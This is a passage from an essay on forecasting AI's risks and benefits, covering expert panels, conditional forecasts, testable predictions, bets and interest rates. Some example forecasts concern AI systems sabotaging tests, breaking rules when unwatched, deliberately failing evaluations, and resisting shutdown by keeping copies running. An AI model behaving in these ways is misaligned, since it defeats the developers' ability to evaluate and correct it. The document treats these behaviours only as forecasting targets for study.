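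Developers could record how long each serious incident went undetected and test whether faults they had corrected in one model returned in the next. Faster detection and lasting corrections across several generations of models would be evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view. If detection slowed or old faults kept returning in forms that were harder to see, Irving's case for a pause would be stronger. Outsiders could follow these trends only if companies published bad results as well as good ones.

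## Forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Participants in the 2023 study made such forecasts when they estimated the chance of catastrophe with and without each sign. In the summer of 2026, members of a much larger group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), estimated the harm and the good that AI would do if it advanced slowly or rapidly up to 2030.

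### The panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. Tetlock and Karger describe a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people governments would be likely to consult, such as the most-cited machine learning researchers, technical staff at leading AI companies and people on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters also take part. A sample of the American public answers the same questions for comparison.

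Panel members can win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on about six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Arvind Narayanan rejects forecasts of extinction, but he advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

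By late 2025, about 280 of the 4,000 experts the institute had listed as possible recruits in the four fields had completed a survey. The institute weights the answers so that the sample resembles the lists in observable characteristics, and this hardly changes the main results. It can't correct for characteristics it doesn't observe, such as how worried people already were about AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the general weaknesses of expert surveys include selection, the framing of questions and anchoring (the pull of a number that people have just seen). They think LEAP's repeated surveys of the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

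### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute asks its panel to imagine three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. These are some of their features in the 2025 wording:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Quick improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
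| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Make coffee and do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people | Do household chores in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

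The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same time. Even in the rapid scenario, regulation or habit could keep AI out of hospitals and courts for years.

In 2025, the institute reported 23% for the "rapid" scenario. This was the share of panellists that the experts expected to choose it, not the probability that it would happen.

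### What the panel expects to go wrong

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI (more than 10% of people dying within five years). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
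| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave it a 12% chance by 2100, without any assumption about how fast AI would advance. LEAP's experts give it a slightly lower chance even when they assume rapid progress. But they include economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI specialists have become less worried.

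Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated how much of that risk each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some of the experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster. By that reasoning, an engineered plague might be attributed to AI because its makers had used a chatbot, so AI's share of the risk can rise even if the expected number of deaths does not.

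The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031. For experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance overall by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). Experts mostly expected the disaster to arise from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

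The experts were also more pessimistic about crime and politics if AI progress was rapid. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expected them to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. They saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

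### What the panel expects to go right

The next survey, from 16 June to 7 July, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these medians for the experts:

| | Recent figure | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
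| Life expectancy in the United States | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

These gains are large but much smaller and slower than the ones Amodei hopes for. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would be the main way to reduce deaths from the three diseases, because the patients who die of them often lack money and a working health service. Some answered that AI might reduce poverty itself.

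Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the panel expects them to grow by only about 6% in 2050 even if AI advances rapidly. That is less than a third of the rate in Amodei's "dream scenario". Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of their usual route to growth.

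*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios to ask economists and others about the United States. In the rapid-progress scenario, experts expected economic growth of around 4% a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and AI to cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs. Economists thought the richest tenth of households would then own 80% of the wealth.

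LEAP's forecasters do not expect AI progress to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In 2025, people worldwide rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced. The average has barely moved in over a decade, despite a pandemic and high inflation. Panellists also mentioned unequal gains and a loss of purpose. Yet they expected American chatbot users to become very attached to AI. They predicted that the average user would want about $450 to give it up for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid.

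### AI's overall impact

In April and May 2026, the panel also estimated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

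A high level can be good or bad, because an AI that ended ageing and one that ended humanity would both be at Level 10. The institute therefore asked separately whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% said it would, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Even so, 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

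A majority can expect a positive effect while the median expert sees up to a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, because good outcomes can still be much more likely than catastrophe. The panel expects rapid progress to bring longer lives, faster growth in rich countries and a higher risk of mass death. These forecasts are compatible, and quoting only the benefits or only the risk makes the panel sound much more hopeful or much more frightened than it is.

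The possible harms and benefits can be roughly compared by counting lives. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10% would add at least 64 million deaths on average, which is 8% of 800 million, or a tenth of humanity. If rapid progress prevented 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases throughout the second half of the century, it would save about 58 million lives. Both totals are probably too low, because a catastrophe might kill far more than a tenth of humanity and better medicine would also prevent deaths from cancer and heart disease. The medians therefore do not show whether faster progress would be better on balance. The calculation also assumes that the speed of progress causes the differences between the two scenarios, which a conditional forecast cannot establish.

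### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

Suppose forecasters in 2025 were asked whether the American economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. Astral Codex Ten points out that they could correctly say yes even if a Democratic victory did no harm. Voters might turn to the Democrats because the economy was already bad, and it might stay bad.

The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine 2,000 equally likely futures. In half of them, the United States and China are in a hostile race, which leads both countries to develop AI quickly and neglect safety. Suppose catastrophe follows in 11% of the futures with a race and 1% of those without one, and the speed of progress doesn't affect either figure.

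| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile race | 900 futures, 99 catastrophes | 100 futures, 11 catastrophes |
| No race | 100 futures, 1 catastrophe | 900 futures, 9 catastrophes |
| All futures | 1,000 futures, 100 catastrophes (10%) | 1,000 futures, 20 catastrophes (2%) |

The bottom row matches the panel's medians exactly, even though speed has no effect on the risk in that row. If an agreement slowed AI development without making the two countries less hostile or more careful, the risk would remain 11%. Ending the race would reduce it to 1%, even if progress stayed rapid.

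Speed probably has some effect, since faster progress leaves less time for testing and for passing laws. But the panel's cybercrime forecasts show that the gap between the scenarios includes more than the effects of what AI can do in 2030. The median expert predicted losses of $31 billion in 2026 if progress up to 2030 is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. AI's abilities in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. The forecasts differ because criminals would probably already have better tools by 2026 if AI were on its way to rapid progress.

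Other factors could make rapid AI progress look safer or more dangerous than it is. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI, companies might advance faster because they had less to fear, and rapid progress would look safer than it would be without the discovery. Government restrictions could make AI both slower and safer, which would make rapid progress look more dangerous than it is. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An American order of 12 June 2026 suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but it did not count because the company had already released them.

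A government deciding what to do needs forecasts that assume a particular action. One study of this kind, by two research groups at MIT, asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk from AI. It defined catastrophe much more loosely than LEAP does, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed that people adopted cost-effective safeguards, only five risks remained above 10%, though all 24 remained above 5%. These answers are nearer to a causal forecast, because people can choose to adopt safeguards.

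Forecasters can also get closer to a causal answer by holding other factors fixed. In the invented example, comparing rapid and slow progress only among the futures that had a race would show that speed made no difference. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI system could forecast each one. The institute is testing whether AI forecasters can tell causes from coincidences in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. In an earlier test, AI systems were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

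### Only one scenario will happen

If AI progress is rapid, nobody will be able to score the forecasts that assumed it would be slow. Prediction markets handle this by refunding bets when the assumed condition isn't met. This is fair to bettors, but it gives them little reason to forecast carefully when they think the condition is unlikely.

The difference in risk between the scenarios matters most for policy, but it can never be scored directly because only one scenario will happen. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, while another gives it 10% either way. They disagree about whether speed matters, but if progress is rapid they will get identical scores, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

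*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had come closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. This is a reason to take the rapid scenario more seriously than the panel did in 2025. The slow scenario's claim that AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways already looks out of date after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but its prediction of modest household robots could still turn out to be right. If AI in 2030 excels at mathematics but is still poor at housework, panellists may disagree about which scenario has happened, and therefore about which forecasts to score.

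### Rapid progress and superintelligence

An AI system could fit the rapid scenario without being a superintelligence. It has to match or surpass the best people in most fields, but it need not greatly exceed them or outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, which is Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence. But a panellist who expects superintelligence by 2030 would also have to choose "rapid", because it is the fastest of the three options.

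The 10% therefore covers very different systems. A forecaster might think that superintelligence will appear in a fifth of the rapid futures and cause a catastrophe in 40% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The average is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

Another forecaster might put the risk at 10% whether or not superintelligence appears. Both would give LEAP the same answer, though one thinks the risk if superintelligence appears is four times as high as the other does.

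Superintelligence could still arrive later in the century if progress is slow up to 2030. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave even odds that such agreement, if it came, would come by 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then (0.80 × 0.50). Some of the 2% risk in the slow scenario may therefore come from very powerful systems that arrive after 2030.

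### The disagreement behind the medians

A median of 10% could come from five experts who answered 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, or from five who answered 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The first group broadly agrees. The second group's average is 26%, and hardly any of its members would accept another's estimate.

LEAP's members often disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%. On questions where the experts gave a range, Tetlock and Karger attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement among the experts and 49% to each expert's uncertainty.

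Asking forecasters to assume a certain speed of AI progress helps show why they disagree. Two economists might forecast different growth because one expects AI to improve more slowly, or because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these causes for long-run forecasts and found that most of the disagreement among experts was about the effects of highly capable AI. Economists' forecasts also varied more when they assumed rapid progress than when they made no assumption about speed. Most of their disagreement about the economy would therefore remain even if they learned by 2030 how fast AI had advanced.

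## How to state a forecast about superintelligence so that it can be tested

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls this description of their disagreement "vague poetry" and then gives the terms of a bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that any year up to the end of 2044 meets at least one listed condition, such as world output at least four times a specified level.

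### The parts of a testable forecast

The bet has a threshold, a deadline and a judge. A full forecast about superintelligence needs seven parts:

- System: which AI counts, and how people would find out that it exists.
- Condition: what the forecast takes for granted, such as the absence of an international ban. If the condition never holds, the forecast is void, not wrong.
- Outcome: what happens, with a threshold that separates yes from no.
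- Date: a deadline, or a period that starts with an identifiable event.
- Probability: a number.
- Judge: the person, panel or published statistic that settles the question, and a substitute in case the judge is no longer there.
- Observations that would lower the probability: earlier results that would count against the forecast, and how far the forecaster would move.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, supply most of these parts for more than 30 forecasts. For example, they give an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system will write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The system must work without detailed guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing, and the mathematician Daniel Litt judges the result. For this forecast, they don't name an earlier result that would make them lower the 85%. Forecasters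 often leave this part out, and it matters most when the outcome is decades away or would kill the people meant to judge the forecast.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a forecast by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future. The forecast passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what the forecaster meant. "AI will transform medicine by 2035" fails, because the clairvoyant could see every hospital in 2035 and still not know what counts as transforming medicine.

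Even a careful question can be hard to resolve if its key term has two definitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in the spring of 2026, it set the threshold at the level of a professional in the top tenth. A footnote to its article on the results describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Suppose the clairvoyant sees a system in 2045 that beats good lawyers at nearly everything but never beats the best ones. That system could be AGI under the main definition but not under the footnote.

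A forecast that passes the clairvoyance test is clear, but it may not be important. A clairvoyant could easily answer the 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists, but we would learn little from the answer about whether AGI is dangerous.

### "Superintelligence will kill everyone"

All the numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. They are not anyone's published estimates. Someone who believes the danger argument might write:

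> If a developer runs a superintelligence by the end of 2040, there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive ten years after it first runs. A superintelligence is an AI system, trained mainly by gradient descent, that beats the best available specialist on at least 190 of 200 cognitive tasks, even when the specialist has ten times as long. Believers and doubters of this forecast each choose five scientists, who write the tasks in 2027 and decide by majority vote which systems qualify.

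A doubter might accept every word except the number and put 1% instead.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors, borrowed from the 2022 tournament, allows the forecast to be resolved without confirming that every human has died. The forecast also doesn't specify a cause of death, so deaths from a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count, but nobody would have to argue about whether AI caused a war that it had helped to plan.

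The hardest question to settle is whether a superintelligence exists, because a company might keep one secret or the system might fail the tests on purpose. The scientists therefore need the right to decide years later, on new evidence, that a system had qualified from the day it started. They could also split five to five, so the two sides should agree on an eleventh member in advance.

Forecasts about events before superintelligence can test a theory about it only if they follow from that theory. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each danger step by step from a hazard to an event to the harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a germ, and the harm is mass death. A forecaster can use this method to ask what people should observe at each step if the theory is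 right.

The danger argument holds that training gives systems unintended goals, that these goals give them reasons to resist control, and that fixing weak systems will not fix strong ones. A believer and a doubter might therefore make these forecasts:

| Earlier result | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, at three leading developers, the newest model sabotages tasks more often than the model of two years before, in the same secret tests | 70% | 20% |
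| By the end of 2028, leading models break rules at least three times as often when all the evidence they have suggests that nobody is watching | 75% | 30% |
| By the end of 2029, at least 10 of 20 faults that developers reported fixing have returned in later models | 60% | 15% |
| By the end of 2030, an AI system has kept copies of itself running for 30 days while its developer tried to shut them all down | 40% | 5% |

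If the four results are independent, the believer gave a probability of 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 1.8% to none of them happening, and the doubter gave it 45%. That outcome would therefore favour the doubter by about 25 to 1. If all four happen, the evidence would favour the believer by 280 to 1. The true ratios would be smaller, because one improvement in training could change several of the results at once.

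The believer could still dismiss a failed forecast by saying that the models of 2030 were too weak to show anything. To prevent this, each side should write down now how much it would change its estimate. The believer might promise to go from 95% to 60% if none of the four happens, and the doubter to go from 1% to 20% if all of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares might refuse because they consider the behaviour of weaker systems hard to predict. They would then need to name another observation that would lower their estimate before anyone builds a superintelligence, or accept that nothing would.

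Manifold, a play-money prediction site, has a market on a later test, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. Users bet on whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if advanced AI systems come to receive a larger share of world income than human workers, and people are still alive within the next 24 months. A snapshot of the market put the chance of an admission at 46%. Survival in such a world would seem to count against his view, but he could fairly answer that many AI systems doing clerical work competently do not amount to a superintelligence.

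### "Superintelligence will end most disease"

A believer in the benefits might write:

> If a developer runs a superintelligence, as defined above, by the end of 2040, and no event kills more than a tenth of humanity in the following ten years, there is a 70% probability that by the end of those ten years the world will have less than half as much disease as in 2025. The measure is the number of healthy years people lose to illness and early death, per 100,000 people and adjusted for age, in the Global Burden of Disease study. Injuries do not count. If the study has ended, the World Health Organization chooses a substitute.

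A doubter might say 10%. Adjusting for age stops an ageing population from hiding medical progress. Halving the burden in ten years requires a fall of about 6.7% a year, more than three times the 2% a year by which cancer death rates have been falling.

The condition that no mass death occurs makes the forecast easier to interpret but also more optimistic. Someone who gives the cures a 70% chance on that condition, and mass death a 20% chance, puts the chance of reaching the cures safely at only 0.8 × 70% = 56%. Ren and Khoja use a similar condition. They give a 75% chance that researchers will develop a therapy that substantially slows or reverses ageing before 2040, if humanity still exists. But they also warn that humans "may not be around long to benefit" from superhuman science, so quoting the 75% alone would misrepresent their view.

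The theory behind this claim is that medicine lacks intelligence more than anything else, and that trials, regulators and health services will not hold up the results for long. Its earlier forecasts might be:

| Earlier result | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029, twice as many drugs that work in a new way enter human trials each year as in 2025 | 75% | 30% |
| By the end of 2031, at least half of the AI-designed drugs that finish phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works, do well enough to go on to phase 3 | 60% | 20% |
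| By the end of 2032, the typical new drug in the United States and Europe has taken less than five years from its first human trial to approval | 45% | 10% |
| In 2033, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together kill fewer than 1.25 million people, half as many as in 2023 | 40% | 5% |

The term "AI-designed" still fails the clairvoyance test, because a chemist might choose one of a thousand molecules an AI system suggested and then alter it. A rule could fix this, for instance by counting a drug only if an AI system proposed the exact molecule that entered trials.

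If AI keeps improving at science but few new drugs appear and most of them fail, the result would count strongly against Amodei's forecast. If many good drugs appear but approval stays slow and the three diseases keep killing people, the result would support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to determine how fast change happens. Amodei could partly blame the slow approvals, because he warned about them in June 2026, but he would still have to postpone his dates. If all four things happen, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that technology takes decades to spread in safety-critical fields would look wrong.

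### Settlement by a later panel

No instrument measures whether AGI exists, so LEAP's question depends on whether most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it does. Assuming they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065.

A panel can apply common sense to cases that a question's wording doesn't cover, but forecasters then have to predict what its members will think about the machines. Members may raise their standards as AI improves, and most of the 2065 panel hasn't been chosen yet. Some panellists will also be judging their own forecasts. A forecaster who expects a stubborn panel should give a later date than one who expects an easily impressed panel, even if the two agree about the technology.

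Ren and Khoja would have historians judge a risk after it has passed. Their last forecast is about whether historians in 2060 will agree that, given the state of the world in 2025, humanity faced a chance above 33% of a catastrophe that killed more than 95% of people by 2055. Their judgment would be useful because a century without disaster could be the result of good luck despite a high risk. By 2060 historians might have found records of plots that nearly succeeded. But they would be survivors judging a danger they had escaped, and they might disagree about how near it came, as historians of the Cuban missile crisis do. Ren and Khoja would also accept a consensus of AI historians, which would be unreliable if AI systems had hidden aims.

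If the extinction forecast comes true, no panel will be left to judge it, so a panel could only ever rule against the person who believed it.

### Reciprocal scoring

The 2022 tournament rewarded long-range forecasts through reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the natural one to converge on.

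Forecasters who are rewarded for giving the same answer can agree on a number without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

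Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for a good Brier score, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table gives the median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

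| Basis of the prize | Error of central forecasts | Error including the stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two groups with a reason to be accurate did about equally well on central forecasts, and both beat the lottery group. When people also had to say how uncertain they were, those who tried to predict the superforecasters' answers did slightly worse than those who tried to predict the true answers.

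The questions resolved in less than four weeks, and people could look up recent figures for most of them. Extinction by 2100 is a very different question, and nobody knows whether superforecasters can forecast it accurately. Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can go wrong: forecasters may expect the other group to be biased, may have information that the other group lacks, may avoid hard work, or may collude. Karger and colleagues think large teams solve the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9 to the 50th power).

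Shared bias is the most serious problem with using this method to forecast superintelligence. In the model behind the method, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own belief and what they expect others to say. If they put the risk at 10%, expect the other group to say 1%, and weight the two aims equally, their best report is 5.5%. If they care only about the prize, it is 1%. This does no harm if everyone's estimate of the truth is unbiased, as the model assumes. But if both groups underestimate AI, the method rewards them for continuing to do so. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues allow that the method might improve forecasts only one to five years ahead, and argue that even this could save a great many lives. That range would cover most of the earlier forecasts in the two examples, but neither of the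 final ones.

### Bets paid in advance

A person who bets on the end of the world can't collect afterwards, so the doubter has to pay first. In January 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values has ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", which is specific enough to settle the bet without further interpretation.

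Ignoring interest, the fair repayment follows from the probability *p* that the world ends. The believer receives $100 for certain and repays an amount *R* with probability 1 − *p*, so the two sides balance when

*R* = 100 ÷ (1 − *p*).

The fair repayment is about $101 if the risk is 1%, $111 if it is 10%, $200 if it is 50% and $1,000 if it is 90%. A repayment of $200 therefore suits anyone who puts the risk above 50%.

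Interest changes this, because money can grow over 13 years without a bet. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 becomes about $129, so $200 is the fair repayment for a 35% risk of doom, not 50%. At 5.5%, $100 becomes about $200, so $200 would be the fair repayment even with no risk of doom. Caplan therefore calls the bet mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He accepted that the bet might be worth making to put two well-known people on record.

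The bet is weak even as a record of Yudkowsky's views, since he commented that it did not necessarily express a strong belief. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, so he wanted Caplan, who kept winning his bets, to bet on human survival.

A shorter loan is better evidence of what the borrower believes. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Greg Colbourn takes $250 and promises to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Because the loan lasts less than four years, its real interest rate is about 19% or more. At a market rate of 2%, Colbourn breaks even only if the risk of the world ending by that date is about 46%.

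The doubter also has to trust the believer to keep enough money for a future that the believer doesn't expect. In comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a participant who appears to be Colbourn offers to bet up to $250,000 and says he could sell a rental house to repay it. Pledging the house as collateral would protect the doubter, but it would also stop the believer from selling it to enjoy the time left, and the bet was supposed to appeal to the believer by providing money to spend in that time.

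Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and concludes that they don't take their own view seriously. His conclusion is fair for someone who is nearly certain of dying by 2030. But someone who puts the risk at 20% has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and would be foolish to risk ruin for a few years of extra spending.

These bets depend on a date, but the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't give one. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post describes an older bet that fits the title better. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence that is not aligned and the world survives. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair if the chance of that outcome is 1%. The commenter can't win just because progress is slow, but the two would have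 to agree that the system was not aligned, which may be hard to establish if everyone is still alive.

### Real interest rates

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill them. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula expresses the idea:

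real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of about 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define aligned transformative AI, gives 31%. Growth of 2% with a 10% chance of extinction each year gives 13%.

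Actual rates are far from those levels. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within historical norms. *AGI and the EMH*, an earlier essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), interpreted low rates as a sign that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market is badly wrong. Halperin claims only that rates count against the most extreme scenarios on short timescales. Growth of 5% a year would astound economists, but he says it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

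Interest rates have since risen, for several possible reasons. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that investors blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) also lists inflation and a strong economy. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates whether or not they ever produce a superintelligence.

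How much interest rates rise at each maturity also matters. According to El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has simulated how markets would react to news of a coming wave of automation. In the simulation, short-term rates do not change, ten-year real rates rise by 4 to 8.5 percentage points, and 30-year rates rise by 14 to 28. Between March and October 2026, the rise was instead larger at shorter maturities. Two-year real rates rose by 1.57 points, ten-year rates by 0.74 and 30-year rates by 0.42.

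In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how US bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Under the standard theory with γ equal to 2, the average fall could mean that investors expected annual growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or that they thought the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless plenty, was 0.098 percentage points lower. Either would be an odd response to news of faster AI progress.

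Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. AI might enrich people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that point in opposite directions. In his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI raises interest rates, because people save more to own a larger share of the AI and demand higher returns in equilibrium. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

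If economists can't agree on whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates, rates are a poor way to predict when it will arrive. They are even worse for predicting whether it would be good or bad, because a ten-point rise looks the same in the formula whether people expect AGI to go well or fear that it will go badly.

### AI systems as forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times also reports a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI had matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week,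 while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

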